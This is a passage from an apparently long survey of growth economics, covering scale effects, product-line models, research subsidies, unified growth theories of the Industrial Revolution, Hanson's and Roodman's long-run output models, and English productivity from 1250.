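For example, suppose a period lasts ten years, η is 3 and μ is 2.5. Firms then choose a q of 1.2, so quality rises by 20 percent a decade, or 1.8 percent a year. If a firm aimed for 10 percent higher quality than this, its sales would rise by 33 percent but its research costs would rise by 35 percent. If it aimed for 10 percent lower quality, it would lose 27 percent of its sales and save 26 percent of its research costs.

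If the population doubled and the number of products stayed the same, each firm would sell about twice as much and could afford more research, and quality would rise by roughly 40 percent a decade. But profits would then exceed the cost of research, so new firms would enter with new products until each product's sales were back at their old level. There would then be twice as many products and twice as many researchers, and each product would again improve by 20 percent a decade.

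Young's solution for the number of products is

number of products = D × L / [(η + D) × f × e^η]

where L is the population and D is the value people place today on one unit of benefit next period. Population appears in this equation but not in the equation for q. It therefore determines how many products there are, but not how fast they improve.

The additional products still make people better off, because different products complement each other. Doubling their number multiplies income per person by 2^(1/η), a gain of 26 percent in the example. Two identical countries that open their borders to each other get the same 26 percent gain once, whereas in Romer's model combining them would permanently raise their growth rate.

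### Research policy and long-run growth

In Young's model, a research subsidy raises growth only if its rate is higher for larger improvements. Suppose the government refunds a quarter of every firm's research spending. Small and large improvements become cheaper by the same percentage, so firms still choose a q of 1.2. Research becomes more profitable, more firms enter, and people get more products, but growth does not change.

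Young found that the market supplies too many products and improves them too slowly, because firms ignore the help their discoveries give to later firms. The best policy would combine a proportional tax on all research with a subsidy that rises with the size of the improvement. In his equations, the best q is the market's q divided by 1 − D. If people value a benefit ten years away at 60 percent of one today, the best q in the example is 3 instead of 1.2, and there would be about one-ninetieth as many products.

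In a simpler version of the theory, which Jones used in 1999 to compare the models, the number of product lines depends on the total population, not the number of researchers. Research per line is then proportional to the share of people in research, so a subsidy that doubles that share raises quality growth from 2 to 4 percent a year for as long as the subsidy lasts. Howitt also finds that research subsidies raise long-run growth. However, these results depend on the details of the model. *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects* (Dinopoulos and Thompson, 1998) extended Young's analysis to a growing population and overturned some of his conclusions about policy. *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies* (Segerstrom, 1998) found that a permanent subsidy lowers long-run growth for a wide range of parameter values. This can happen in such models if the subsidy increases the number of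 products by a larger percentage than the number of researchers.

The models in which subsidies raise growth also fit the postwar evidence less well. Between 1950 and the late 1980s the American population grew by about 60 percent, while the number of researchers rose about fivefold. If product lines had grown in proportion to population, research per line would have tripled, and growth should have tripled too. Young's model avoids this prediction because the number of products rises with the amount of research, whatever causes the increase. For the same reason, an ordinary subsidy has no effect on growth in his model. Making growth respond to research policy brings back part of the failed prediction, since the share of people in research rose. Economists later tested whether the number of product lines grew fast enough to offset the increase in research.

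### Growth with a constant population

If the population is constant in Young's model, so are the number of products and the research on each. Since φ is 1, constant research raises quality at a constant rate, and income per person can keep growing at that rate forever. In Jones's 1995 model, income would still rise but its growth rate would fall towards zero. Young regarded this as a weakness.

Some explanations for new product lines lack this property. *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory* (Dinopoulos and Şener, 2007) describes a mechanism from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1998 textbook, in which people occasionally start a new line while imitating an existing one. If each person has a probability ξ of doing so per year, a population of L adds ξ × L lines a year. The number of lines per person eventually settles at ξ/n, where n is the population growth rate. With a probability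 of one in a thousand and population growth of 1 percent, there is eventually one line for every ten people.

This makes the number of lines proportional to population, as the theory requires. But the number of lines per person is inversely proportional to the population growth rate, n. If population growth falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the number of lines per person eventually doubles, which halves both research per line and the growth of quality. If the population stops growing, people still add lines every year, so research per line shrinks towards zero and growth fades. Assuming that old lines also disappear at a constant rate can prevent this. Young's products effectively disappear each period, because firms must pay for them again.

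### Jones's general model

Jones put the theories into one framework by assuming that the number of product lines, B, is

B = L^β

The number of lines never changes if β is 0, as in the models of the early 1990s, and grows in proportion to population if β is 1, as in the models of Young, Peretto, and Dinopoulos and Thompson. If a share s of the population does research, each line has s × L^(1−β) researchers, so doubling the population multiplies the number of researchers per line by 2^(1−β).

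| β | Research per line after population doubles | Growth of quality if φ = 1 (initially 2% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100% | 4% |
| 0.9 | +7% | 2.14% |
| 1 | unchanged | 2% |
| 1.1 | −7% | 1.87% |

If the population keeps growing, these small differences accumulate. With population growth of 1 percent a year and β at 0.9, the growth rate of quality rises from 2 percent to 2.2 percent after a century and 5.4 percent after a thousand years. With β at 1.1, it falls to 1.8 percent after a century and 0.7 percent after a thousand years.

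Income also depends on the variety of products. Let θ − 1 be the exponent on variety, equal to 1/η in Young's model, so that with η equal to 3, doubling the number of products raises income by 26 percent. If A is the quality of products and λ is 1, then

growth of income per person = (θ − 1)βn + σδs × L^(1−β) / A^(1−φ)

The first term is growth from additional products and the second is growth from better ones. (Jones's paper has θ where this equation has θ − 1, but that overlooks the fact that each line gets fewer production workers as the number of lines rises. Dinopoulos and Şener's version allows for this, and Jones's comparison of the models does not depend on it.)

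The equation gives the long-run result for every combination of β and φ, provided the population grows at a constant rate. Jones drew these results as a map, which can be written as a table.

| | φ below 1 | φ = 1 | φ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Steady growth, proportional to n | Growth rises without limit | Finite-time blow-up |
| β = 1 | Steady growth, proportional to n | Steady growth that depends on the research share | Finite-time blow-up |
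| β above 1 | Steady growth, proportional to n | Steady growth, proportional to n | Blow-up or steady growth, depending on the starting point |

The left-hand column behaves like Jones's 1995 model. If β is below 1, research per line keeps rising and offsets the growing difficulty of discovery. If β is 1 or more, research per line does not rise, and quality growth fades, leaving only growth in variety. Quality growth also fades if φ is 1 and β is above 1, because research per line falls.

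In the bottom right-hand corner, thinner research slows quality growth while φ speeds it up. Suppose β and φ are both 1.1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year. If quality initially grows by less than 1 percent a year, its growth fades to zero. If quality initially grows by 2 percent a year, it becomes infinite after about 690 years.

Steady growth that responds to research policy appears in only one of the nine cells, where β and φ both equal exactly 1. But every cell includes a scale effect. Even in that one, a larger population has more products and therefore a higher income, which is the weak scale effect. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and θ − 1 is one-third, the additional variety adds a third of a percentage point to growth every year. Jones pointed out that three of the papers he reviewed had "growth without scale effects" in their titles, although all three had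 removed only the effect on long-run growth rates.

### The objection that two values must be exact

In his 2004 survey, Jones called the policy result "very fragile" because it depends on both β = 1 and φ = 1. Young had already acknowledged that a scale effect of exactly zero is a special case. In Young's model, larger economies grow more slowly if better quality attracts fewer additional buyers when more products are available. If existing products make it cheaper to develop new ones, as in Romer's model, larger economies grow permanently faster and the strong scale effect returns.

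The models can describe a century well even if φ and β are not exactly 1. Over that time, a φ of 0.95 slows growth only slightly and a β of 0.9 speeds it up by about as much, but a φ of 0.5 halves it. The objection is therefore more serious if it is about why either value should be near 1, rather than exactly 1.

Dinopoulos and Şener answer that economists routinely accept other exact assumptions, such as constant returns to scale in standard theory. The comparison does not help much, because a firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory, but there is no similar reason why doubling existing knowledge should double the number of discoveries.

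They also cite the economist Jonathan Temple, who warned that the long run is a theoretical abstraction and that predictions about it may be impossible to test. He said nobody should reject a growth model merely because its long-run results depend on exact values. This is a good defence of using the models to predict growth over a few decades, but a weaker defence of the claim that policy can change growth permanently, because that claim is about the long run.

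### Entry as a reason for β to equal 1

A better reply is that competition determines β. If the number of products grew more slowly than the population, each product's market would expand and profits would attract new firms. If the number of products grew faster, firms would fail to cover their costs and some would leave. In Young's model, this entry and exit makes the number of products exactly proportional to the population.

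Dinopoulos and Şener suggest that some market mechanism lies behind every model of this type. In one that Dinopoulos developed with Constantinos Syropoulos, the number of products never changes. Leading firms protect their profits with lawyers and trade secrets, which makes research harder for challengers. Lawyers are a fixed share of the population, so a larger population has more researchers but also more obstacles to research, and the two effects cancel. Dinopoulos and Şener contrast such mechanisms with Jones's model, which they think simply assumes that research gets harder. That is a little unfair, since Kortum had derived this growing difficulty from a model of how researchers search for better techniques.

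Entry explains β = 1 only if the cost of adding a product, measured in labour, does not depend on how many products already exist. If that cost rises by 1 percent whenever the number of products rises by 10 percent, β is about 0.91. Jones makes a similar point with an equation for new product lines:

dB/dt = L × B^γ

In the long run β equals 1/(1 − γ), so β is 1 only if γ (gamma) is 0, which means that existing lines neither help nor hinder the creation of new ones. If γ is 0.5, β is 2, and the number of lines grows twice as fast as the population. With entry, β therefore results from an economic process instead of being an arbitrary number, and a value near 1 is plausible. But entry does not explain why φ should be 1.

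### Peretto's more robust models

Peretto later used entry to remove the need for the other exact value as well. In the model in *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto 2018), output can rise more than in proportion to the knowledge that drives growth, yet income growth still settles at a constant rate. This result holds over a range of parameter values.

*Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) extends this to the case in which output rises less than in proportion to knowledge. Firms accumulate knowledge through their own research. If additional knowledge becomes more and more valuable, which would normally make growth accelerate, firms become more profitable, others enter, and each firm's market share shrinks. Each firm then has fewer sales to gain from a better product, so it has less reason to do research. If additional knowledge instead becomes less valuable, entry slows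 and the remaining firms have larger markets. In both cases market shares adjust until each firm's return to research is constant.

This answers the objection about exact values. Entry corrects departures from steady growth, so the returns to knowledge don't have to take one exact value. Policy can still change the growth rate permanently. Massari and Peretto estimated their growth equation on data from many countries since the Industrial Revolution and found increasing returns to firms' knowledge. If they are right, entry must be strong enough to prevent the acceleration that these returns would otherwise cause.

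In the model of Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), policy can affect the growth rate even though discovery gets harder within each firm. New firms introduce technologies and improve them until they run out of ideas and leave the market. Their replacements bring technologies with new room for improvement, so the whole economy can grow steadily even if φ is below 1 for each product. But for growth to remain exponential, new technologies must keep offering the same percentage gains however advanced the economy already is. This amounts to assuming that φ is 1 at the level of new technologies, which still needs to be explained.

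### Would fewer products mean much faster growth?

If growth stayed constant only because firms spread research over more and more products, concentrating research on fewer products should have made growth much faster. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell argues that this implication is extreme enough to count against the whole approach.

Suppose β and φ equal 1, quality grows by 2 percent a year, and halving the number of products lowers income by 21 percent. If a government closed half the product lines and moved their researchers to the other half, research per line would double and growth would rise to 4 percent. Income would catch up with its old path in about 12 years and then pull far ahead. Closing nine lines in ten would lower income by 54 percent, but growth would rise to 20 percent and income would catch up in just over four years. With 99 lines in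 100 closed, it would catch up in about nine months. If there were no minimum number of products, and researchers could change products instantly, the economy could produce an unlimited amount in an arbitrarily short time.

Nobody thinks this is possible, and Trammell notes that any country, or even a large firm or charity, could have tried it. Researchers getting in each other's way would not prevent it. If λ is 0.5 within each line, halving the number of products still raises growth from 2 to 2.8 percent, which makes up for the initial loss in about 28 years. Ruling it out requires returns that diminish much more severely. They do in Young's model, where doubling research per product only adds a fixed amount to q. This keeps the possible gains finite, although they are still very large in the earlier example.

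*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as multiplying income about a hundredfold. The paper questions the evidence for severely diminishing returns, and points out that if extra research on a product barely speeds up progress, new products have hardly any scale effect to remove.

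This is a serious problem for the claim that product lines are the main reason growth did not accelerate, though Trammell thinks they may still explain a smaller part of the fall in research productivity. Peretto's models solve the problem of exact values, but according to Trammell they make this one worse, because they imply even higher returns to concentrated research.

### Whether every growth model needs an exact value

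Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, try to defend φ = 1 without any role for entry. They argue that φ only has to approach 1 as the stock of knowledge becomes very large. Growth continues without population growth if each additional piece of knowledge keeps contributing at least some minimum amount to new discoveries. In their example, whether this condition holds depends on how easily knowledge can replace researchers. If substitution is easy (an elasticity above 1), the growth rate of knowledge settles at a constant. If it is difficult, knowledge eventually grows only as fast as the population. The usual idea production function is the borderline case.

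Their example removes one exact assumption but still relies on another, that doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles the number of discoveries. If discoveries slightly less than doubled, growth would still fade without population growth. When substitution is easy, the equation also lets knowledge keep growing with no researchers at all, and the long-run growth rate no longer depends on how many people do research. The example therefore supports the possibility of endless growth, but not the claim that research policy can change the growth rate.

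Jones argues that any model of steady exponential growth needs some quantity that grows in proportion to itself, which explains why the exact assumption keeps reappearing. Objections to this assumption predate these models and were one reason theories of self-sustaining growth did not catch on in the 1960s. In 1994, Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns to capital. Economists could stop requiring perfectly steady growth, but Jones doubts that this would help much, because any model that fits 125 years of American growth probably needs an equation that is at least nearly proportional.

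The argument also applies to Jones's own model, which assumes that population grows in proportion to its size. Relying on an exact assumption is therefore not enough reason to reject the product-line models. But Jones's assumption is easier to defend, and in a growing population the simple product-line models need φ = 1 and β = 1 in addition to it. Peretto's models reduce this disadvantage because entry produces the constant returns to research that other models have to assume.

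If the population stops growing, as the United Nations expects the world's to do in the 2080s, the number of product lines in Jones's general model stops growing too. The value of β then still affects how fast the economy grows, but whether growth fades depends entirely on φ. Jones's 1995 model implies that growth in income per person will then fade, while a product-line model with φ equal to 1 implies that it will continue.

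## 1999 to 2026: explaining ancient acceleration and modern steady growth together

Most growth models of the 1990s take population growth as given. This is a reasonable simplification for a single century, but over ten thousand years it leaves out much of what needs explaining, because better technology allowed the population to grow. From 1999 onward, economists built models of the whole period in which parents decide how many children to have. They wanted one set of equations to produce thousands of years of accelerating population growth, then rising incomes and falling birth rates, and finally steady economic growth.

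### The loop between ideas and people

Kremer had already shown that growth can accelerate even if φ is well below 1, because ideas support more people, who then have more ideas. Once higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children, the same φ no longer produces this acceleration.

Suppose technology improves by 10 percent, land's share of income is one-third, and λ is 1. If the population grows until income per person is back at its old level, it grows by 33 percent, so a third more people are inventing. With φ at 0.5, the larger stock of knowledge lowers the growth rate of technology by about 5 percent, but the extra inventors more than offset this, and technology grows 27 percent faster than before. If parents use the higher income for something other than children, there are no extra inventors, and technology grows about 5 percent more slowly than before.

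| φ | Change in technology's growth rate if population adjusts | Change if population does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +33% | none |
| 0.5 | +27% | −5% |
| 0 | +21% | −9% |
| −1 | +10% | −17% |

Even a φ of −1, roughly the value that fits American growth since 1950, is therefore compatible with ancient acceleration, so research does not have to work differently in the two periods. Falling fertility is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. Growth then stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising for some other reason, such as a growing share of people doing research.

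### Jones's simulation from 25,000 BC

Charles Jones built a model of this kind in 1999. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), he set out to explain why living standards hardly changed for thousands of years, even as technology and population increased, and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

People in his model divide their time between working and raising children. A higher wage lets them afford more children, but it also means that they give up more income for every hour they spend with them. A simplified version shows how the balance between these effects changes. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

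√(c − 1) + v × √b

where c is consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, b is the number of children, and v is the weight the person gives to children. If the wage for working full time is w, the best share of time to spend on children is

k × (w − 1) / [w × (w + k)]

where k combines v with the number of children a person could raise full time. The table uses a k of 3.

| Wage (multiples of subsistence) | Share of time spent on children |
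|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 12 | 18% |
| 24 | 11% |

Close to subsistence, people spend nearly all their time earning enough to survive, so a small rise in the wage frees a lot of time for children. At high wages, the income lost by spending time on children matters more, and fertility falls. Mortality in Jones's model also declines as people become better off, so population growth rises at first and slows later.

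Jones took his population figures from Kremer, starting with 3.34 million people in 25,000 BC, and adjusted the dates slightly so that the model could advance in 25-year steps. In each step, the population grew by about 0.03 percent between 25,000 and 10,000 BC, by 1.8 percent between 5000 BC and AD 1, and by about 65 percent at the rate of the 1960s. That corresponds to 2.0006, 2.04 and 3.3 surviving children per couple. Births and deaths must therefore almost cancel for most of the simulation. The Malthusian part of the model ensures this by pulling people back towards subsistence.

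The research equation is the idea production function with φ set to 0.5. The number of inventors depends on population and on how well invention pays. Jones assumes that inventors as a group receive a fraction of output, which represents property rights and other institutions that reward them. People move between inventing and producing until both pay equally, so the share of workers who invent equals the share of output that inventors receive.

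Jones found that the increase in this fraction was the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth. Without it, industrialisation in his simulation comes more than 300 years later. Kremer's simple equation helps to explain the long delay, because it shows that when few people are inventing, even a large proportional change in their number takes centuries to have its full effect. With his estimate of 0.524 percent annual growth per billion people, the population takes 237 years to grow from its level in 1500 to its level in 1800, but 474 years if half as large a share of people invent.

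In Jones's model, an industrial revolution is inevitable as long as some people invent, because the loop keeps accelerating until incomes take off. But institutions strongly influence when it happens. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, considers Jones's work the most ambitious attempt to fit such a model to historical data.

The loop is better supported than the conclusion about institutions. Nobody recorded what fraction of output inventors received in the Bronze Age or the Middle Ages, so Jones had to infer it from his model. Anything else that made invention more common, such as printing or cheaper travel, could appear in his estimates as a larger share for inventors. He also leaves open why institutions improved when they did. If richer and more populous societies tend to develop better institutions, the improvement is partly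 a result of the loop rather than a separate cause of growth.

### Education and the switch away from land

In 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil published a different explanation for falling fertility. In their model, rapid technological change makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with unfamiliar methods. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling.

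Once parents are comfortably above subsistence, they devote a fixed share of their time to children. If this share is 30 percent and a child without schooling takes 15 percent of a parent's time, each parent has two children. If schooling adds another 10 percent per child, the number of children per parent falls to 1.2. Every child in the model has a single parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant.

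In Galor and Weil's model, as in Kremer's, a larger population speeds up technological change. While the population is small, technology improves too slowly to make schooling worthwhile, and parents spend extra income on having more children. Eventually the population grows and technology improves fast enough that parents start paying for education. Educated people invent more, which speeds up technological change and makes education still more valuable. The economy thus passes through three stages: stagnation, a period in which population and income both rise, and modern growth with small families.

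Economists have some direct evidence that technological change increases schooling. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found in 1996 that the new crops of India's green revolution raised the return to schooling, and that families responded by sending more children to school. This is a single case of technology arriving from outside, and it doesn't show that the same effect caused Europe's fall in fertility.

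In Galor and Weil's model, parents respond to how fast technology is changing, so a slowdown would reduce schooling and raise fertility again. In Jones's model, high wages keep families small even if technology stops improving.

Their model explains the fall in fertility better than it explains the steadiness of modern growth. It retains the strong scale effect, because the growth rate of technology depends on the size of the population as well as on education. If the population keeps growing after the transition, as it did in the twentieth century, economic growth keeps accelerating. Growth is steady in the modern stage only if the population is constant.

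Education could also keep the loop going. In Roodman's illustrative model of the world economy, better technology leads people to put fewer resources into having children and more into educating them. Growth still explodes because he gives people and education equal weight in production, so the gain in education offsets the loss in population. In that example, it explodes for any φ above −8, since capital, population and education all expand with output. But his model allows education to grow without limit. If a person can usefully spend only so many years at school, education can replace population growth only temporarily.

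Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published a model in 2002 that works without the loop. The economy can use an old technology that requires land and a new one that requires only labour and capital. Hansen and Prescott assume that both improve at constant rates, the old technology by 3.2 percent per 35-year generation and the new one by 51.8 percent. At first the new technology is so unproductive that nobody uses it. With land's share of income at 30 percent, improvements in the old technology let the population double about every 230 years, while income per person stays the same.

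The new technology becomes profitable once firms using it can cover the wages and interest that firms using the old one pay. If it starts at a hundredth of the required productivity, this takes about 390 years. Workers and capital then move into it. Because the new technology does not need land, a growing population no longer lowers income per person, which eventually doubles every 35 years.

Aggregate growth accelerates in this model although neither technology improves any faster than before. This explains why centuries of invention could leave wages unchanged and why wages later rose quickly. But the model doesn't explain what causes growth, because it assumes that a land-free technology was improving by more than 1 percent a year before anyone used it. Hansen and Prescott also take the link between income and population growth from historical data instead of deriving it from parents'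 decisions.

| Theory | What starts modern growth | Why population growth slows | What the theory assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | More inventors and better rewards for invention | Time with children costs more as wages rise | Changes in institutions |
| Galor and Weil | Population growth makes technology change fast enough to reward schooling | Parents have fewer children and educate them more | Faster change raises the return to schooling |
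| Hansen and Prescott | Land-free technology becomes profitable | A historical pattern, with no choice by parents | Constant improvement in both technologies |

### Hanson's growth modes

Growth accelerates gradually in Jones's loop, while Hansen and Prescott's economy switches from one kind of growth to another. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that either process could have produced the phase of growth since the Industrial Revolution, which has been much faster and shorter than earlier phases. If a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate, can explain the record as well as one accelerating curve, the record is weaker evidence for the loop.

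Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of world output as a few eras of exponential growth. He used De Long's estimates from 10,000 BC onward and added two older population figures: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. He fitted these 54 data points with a sum of exponential curves. The fastest-growing curve starts as a tiny part of the total but eventually makes up most of it.

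Four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and becomes infinite in 2004. This comparison favours the exponentials too much, because they have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three. Hanson could interpret three of the curves as hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year curve seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

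He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that allows some transitions to be more gradual than others. If x is output from the old way of growing and y is output from the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two growth rates, with a weight of y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new one.

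| Mode | Doubling time | Date it becomes dominant | a for the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

These estimates come from the May 2000 version, which Hanson later revised. With three modes, the average error is 1.7 percent. Hanson interprets the high a for farming as a sign that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and the low a for industry as a sign that farming and industry helped each other. The transition to industry is slow, with the new mode's weight taking about 425 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

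This version predicts that world output growth should have risen from about 5 percent a year in 2000 to 5.5 percent in 2019, on its way to 11 percent, so output should have grown about 2.7-fold over those years. According to Roodman's figures, it only doubled. De Long's series includes an extra fourfold increase since 1800 to allow for better and more varied products. Even with a similar allowance after 2000, output grew only about 2.3-fold, so the transition has not continued as the fitted curve implied.

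Each growth mode in Hanson's table is roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before it. If the pattern repeats, a future mode would double output every one to two weeks, and he thought it might arrive within a century. But he had only three transitions, and one of them compares human economic growth with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Two or three observations are far too few to show a regular pattern.

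Roodman also criticises the early data. The figure of half a million people comes from an error in multiplying an inhabited area by a population density, and the correct result is almost ten million. The figure for two million years ago is a genetic estimate of how many people were ancestors of those living today, so the total population could have been larger.

A more basic problem is that the model, taken literally, implies that every growth mode has existed from the beginning. In the version with four curves, industry doubles every 15 years and becomes dominant in 1903. If that curve is extended backwards, industry's output falls below what one person could produce in about the fifteenth century. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy is large, dense or advanced enough, and that a larger economy has more chances of discovering one. This is plausible, but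 it makes discovery depend on scale again, so a history with distinct eras can still contain the feedback loop between scale and discovery.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman instead tested how well a single accelerating process describes history if random events can speed it up or hold it back. His equation for world output, Y, is roughly

growth rate of Y = a × Y^m + d + random shocks

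Without d and the shocks, this is von Foerster's equation applied to output instead of population. The exponent m measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy, and d is usually negative because machines wear out and people forget skills.

Kremer had added a random error to each historical period's overall growth rate. In Roodman's model, shocks occur continuously and their effects accumulate. An epidemic that delays an invention also leaves fewer people to make later inventions, so a small early shock can shift the whole path by centuries. Roodman built a series for world output from Maddison's income estimates and mostly the same ancient population figures that Kremer used. For 10,000 BC, he assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. Because the oldest observations are so uncertain, he gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

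His preferred estimate of m is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so doubling world output raises its growth rate by 46 percent. Starting from its 2019 level, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's simulations.

| Data | Estimate of m | Median date of blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
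| From 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on these results. When Roodman lowered or raised all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But he relied on the same few sources throughout, so this check would not detect a mistake in how historians had estimated population.

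The last two rows of the table raise more doubt about the model. With data up to 2000, the preferred series gives a median date of 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data makes the date sixteen years later. The date from De Long's series has already passed. In Roodman's tests, growth in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is surprisingly high in the model's predicted range, and from 1960 onward each observation falls lower in that range than the one before. A process with a constant m and independent shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

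The model does even worse with the whole history of the human genus. Starting from output in 1 million BC, it implies a 98 percent chance that humanity never reaches sustained growth. Roodman thinks the evolution of language may have changed the growth process, which is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BC. In simulations of world income per person, the typical path becomes infinite before 6600 BC, because a single equation cannot produce thousands of years of near-constant income followed by a sudden rise.

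Roodman's results are good evidence that growth tended to rise with the size of the economy over the past twelve thousand years, but poor evidence that it still does, because his equation predicts neither the Industrial Revolution nor the steadier growth after it. In Jones's model, falling fertility weakens the response of growth to output. Roodman's equation cannot capture this effect because it does not treat population separately.

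Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He shows that when a model includes natural resources that production uses up, the explosion can turn into a collapse, and he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than growth theory usually assumes. He also argues that economists can explain acceleration better than steady growth. Jones had proposed population growth as the natural source of steady exponential growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth of income per person hardly changed. This is a fair challenge to the simplest version of Jones's theory, though Americans also use ideas from a much larger world, and the share of people doing research has risen. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a more agnostic view, in which neither explanation is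 reliable but past increases in growth are reason enough to think another is possible.

### English productivity since 1250

World output before 1800 is too poorly known to show whether technology was improving gradually or hardly at all. England has much better records of wages and population, which *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870.

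With a fixed amount of land and unchanged technology, more workers mean lower wages. Plotted against each other, wages and population then move along a single downward-sloping curve. If technology improves, the curve shifts, and the same number of workers can earn more. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − slope × population

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the slope from the Black Death, which killed about a third of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a slope of 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent. They skipped the 1350s because a 1351 law tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

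Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. After that, population and wages began to rise together, which is possible only if the curve shifted. The table gives estimates of productivity growth per decade from three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
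|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, constant importance of land | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, importance of land falling after 1760 (preferred) | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The preferred version supports part of Hansen and Prescott's explanation. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760 even though labour and capital increased enormously, so land must have become less important in production. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. Coal made this possible by replacing firewood and the food and fodder that fuelled human and animal muscle. Its share of energy in England and Wales rose from 11 percent in 1560 to 92 percent in 1850. Ignoring the change in land's importance raises estimated productivity growth from 5 to 16 percent per decade. The distinction between this change and productivity growth is partly a matter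 of definition, since people had to invent the steam engine before coal could replace land.

But the decline in land's importance began more than a century and a half after productivity growth did, so it cannot explain why that growth started. The political settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with making property secure, also came too late. In the simplest version, productivity had already risen by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. Institutions that reward invention could still have mattered, as Jones's model implies, but in England the initial change must have come earlier. Bouscasse and colleagues mention the Reformation, printing and expanding trade as candidates, but their estimates cannot distinguish among them.

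The date is less certain than the table suggests. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth increased before 1640 is only 59 percent, although the richer versions put a high probability on 1600. Gregory Clark had earlier estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute their disagreement with him partly to an error in his first series and partly to different methods. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, by contrast, found that income per person grew slowly from 1270 onward.

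These estimates would show separate eras even if growth had accelerated gradually, because Bouscasse and colleagues allow average productivity growth to change only twice, once between 1550 and 1800 and once in 1810. The estimates also don't rule out Kremer's slow early progress. World population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade, which is well within the margin of error around their estimate of zero and would have raised productivity by only about 15 percent over 340 years. England could also have been catching up with more advanced places after 1600, in which case the change there would be weak evidence about the world's stock of ideas.

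The English record is better evidence of how population responds to income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took at least a century to recover half its losses. Kremer's simple model, in which population adjusts at once, is therefore unrealistic for a single country over a few generations. The slow response also means that incomes could rise a long way before fertility fell. If land had stayed as important as it was in 1860, productivity growth of 6 percent per decade would eventually have raised wages 18-fold, even if people had kept responding to income as they did before. Falling fertility is therefore not needed to explain how people first escaped subsistence, though it is needed to stop growth from accelerating.

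The high estimate for land also narrows the range of φ that can explain ancient acceleration. If land's exponent was 0.54 instead of one-third, a 10 percent improvement in technology supports only 19 percent more people. With λ at 1, the loop then accelerates growth only if φ is above about −0.85. Values of 0 and 0.5 are still well above that threshold, but a φ of −1 can no longer explain the acceleration unless land mattered less in other parts of the world or a rising share of people became inventors.

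## 2002 to 2022: where US growth came from, and what a shrinking population would do

In Jones's 1995 model, a rise in the share of people doing research speeds up growth for a while and then leaves income on a higher path. More schooling has the same kind of effect. In the United States, the share of adults who had finished high school rose from under a quarter in 1940 to more than 80 percent in 1993, and the share of workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. These increases should have raised growth above its usual rate before it later fell back, but growth stayed near 2 percent.

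### How one-off increases can imitate steady growth

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) proposed that growth stayed steady because the increases continued. Solow's model gives a simple example. In that model, a single increase in the investment rate raises income only once. But suppose the rate rises by 1 percent every year, from 10 percent of income to 10.1 percent and so on. With capital's share at one-third, income per person can then grow by 0.5 percent a year without any new technology. The investment rate would take about 230 years to reach 100 percent, and someone looking at the growth figures for the first century would see no sign that growth had to end.

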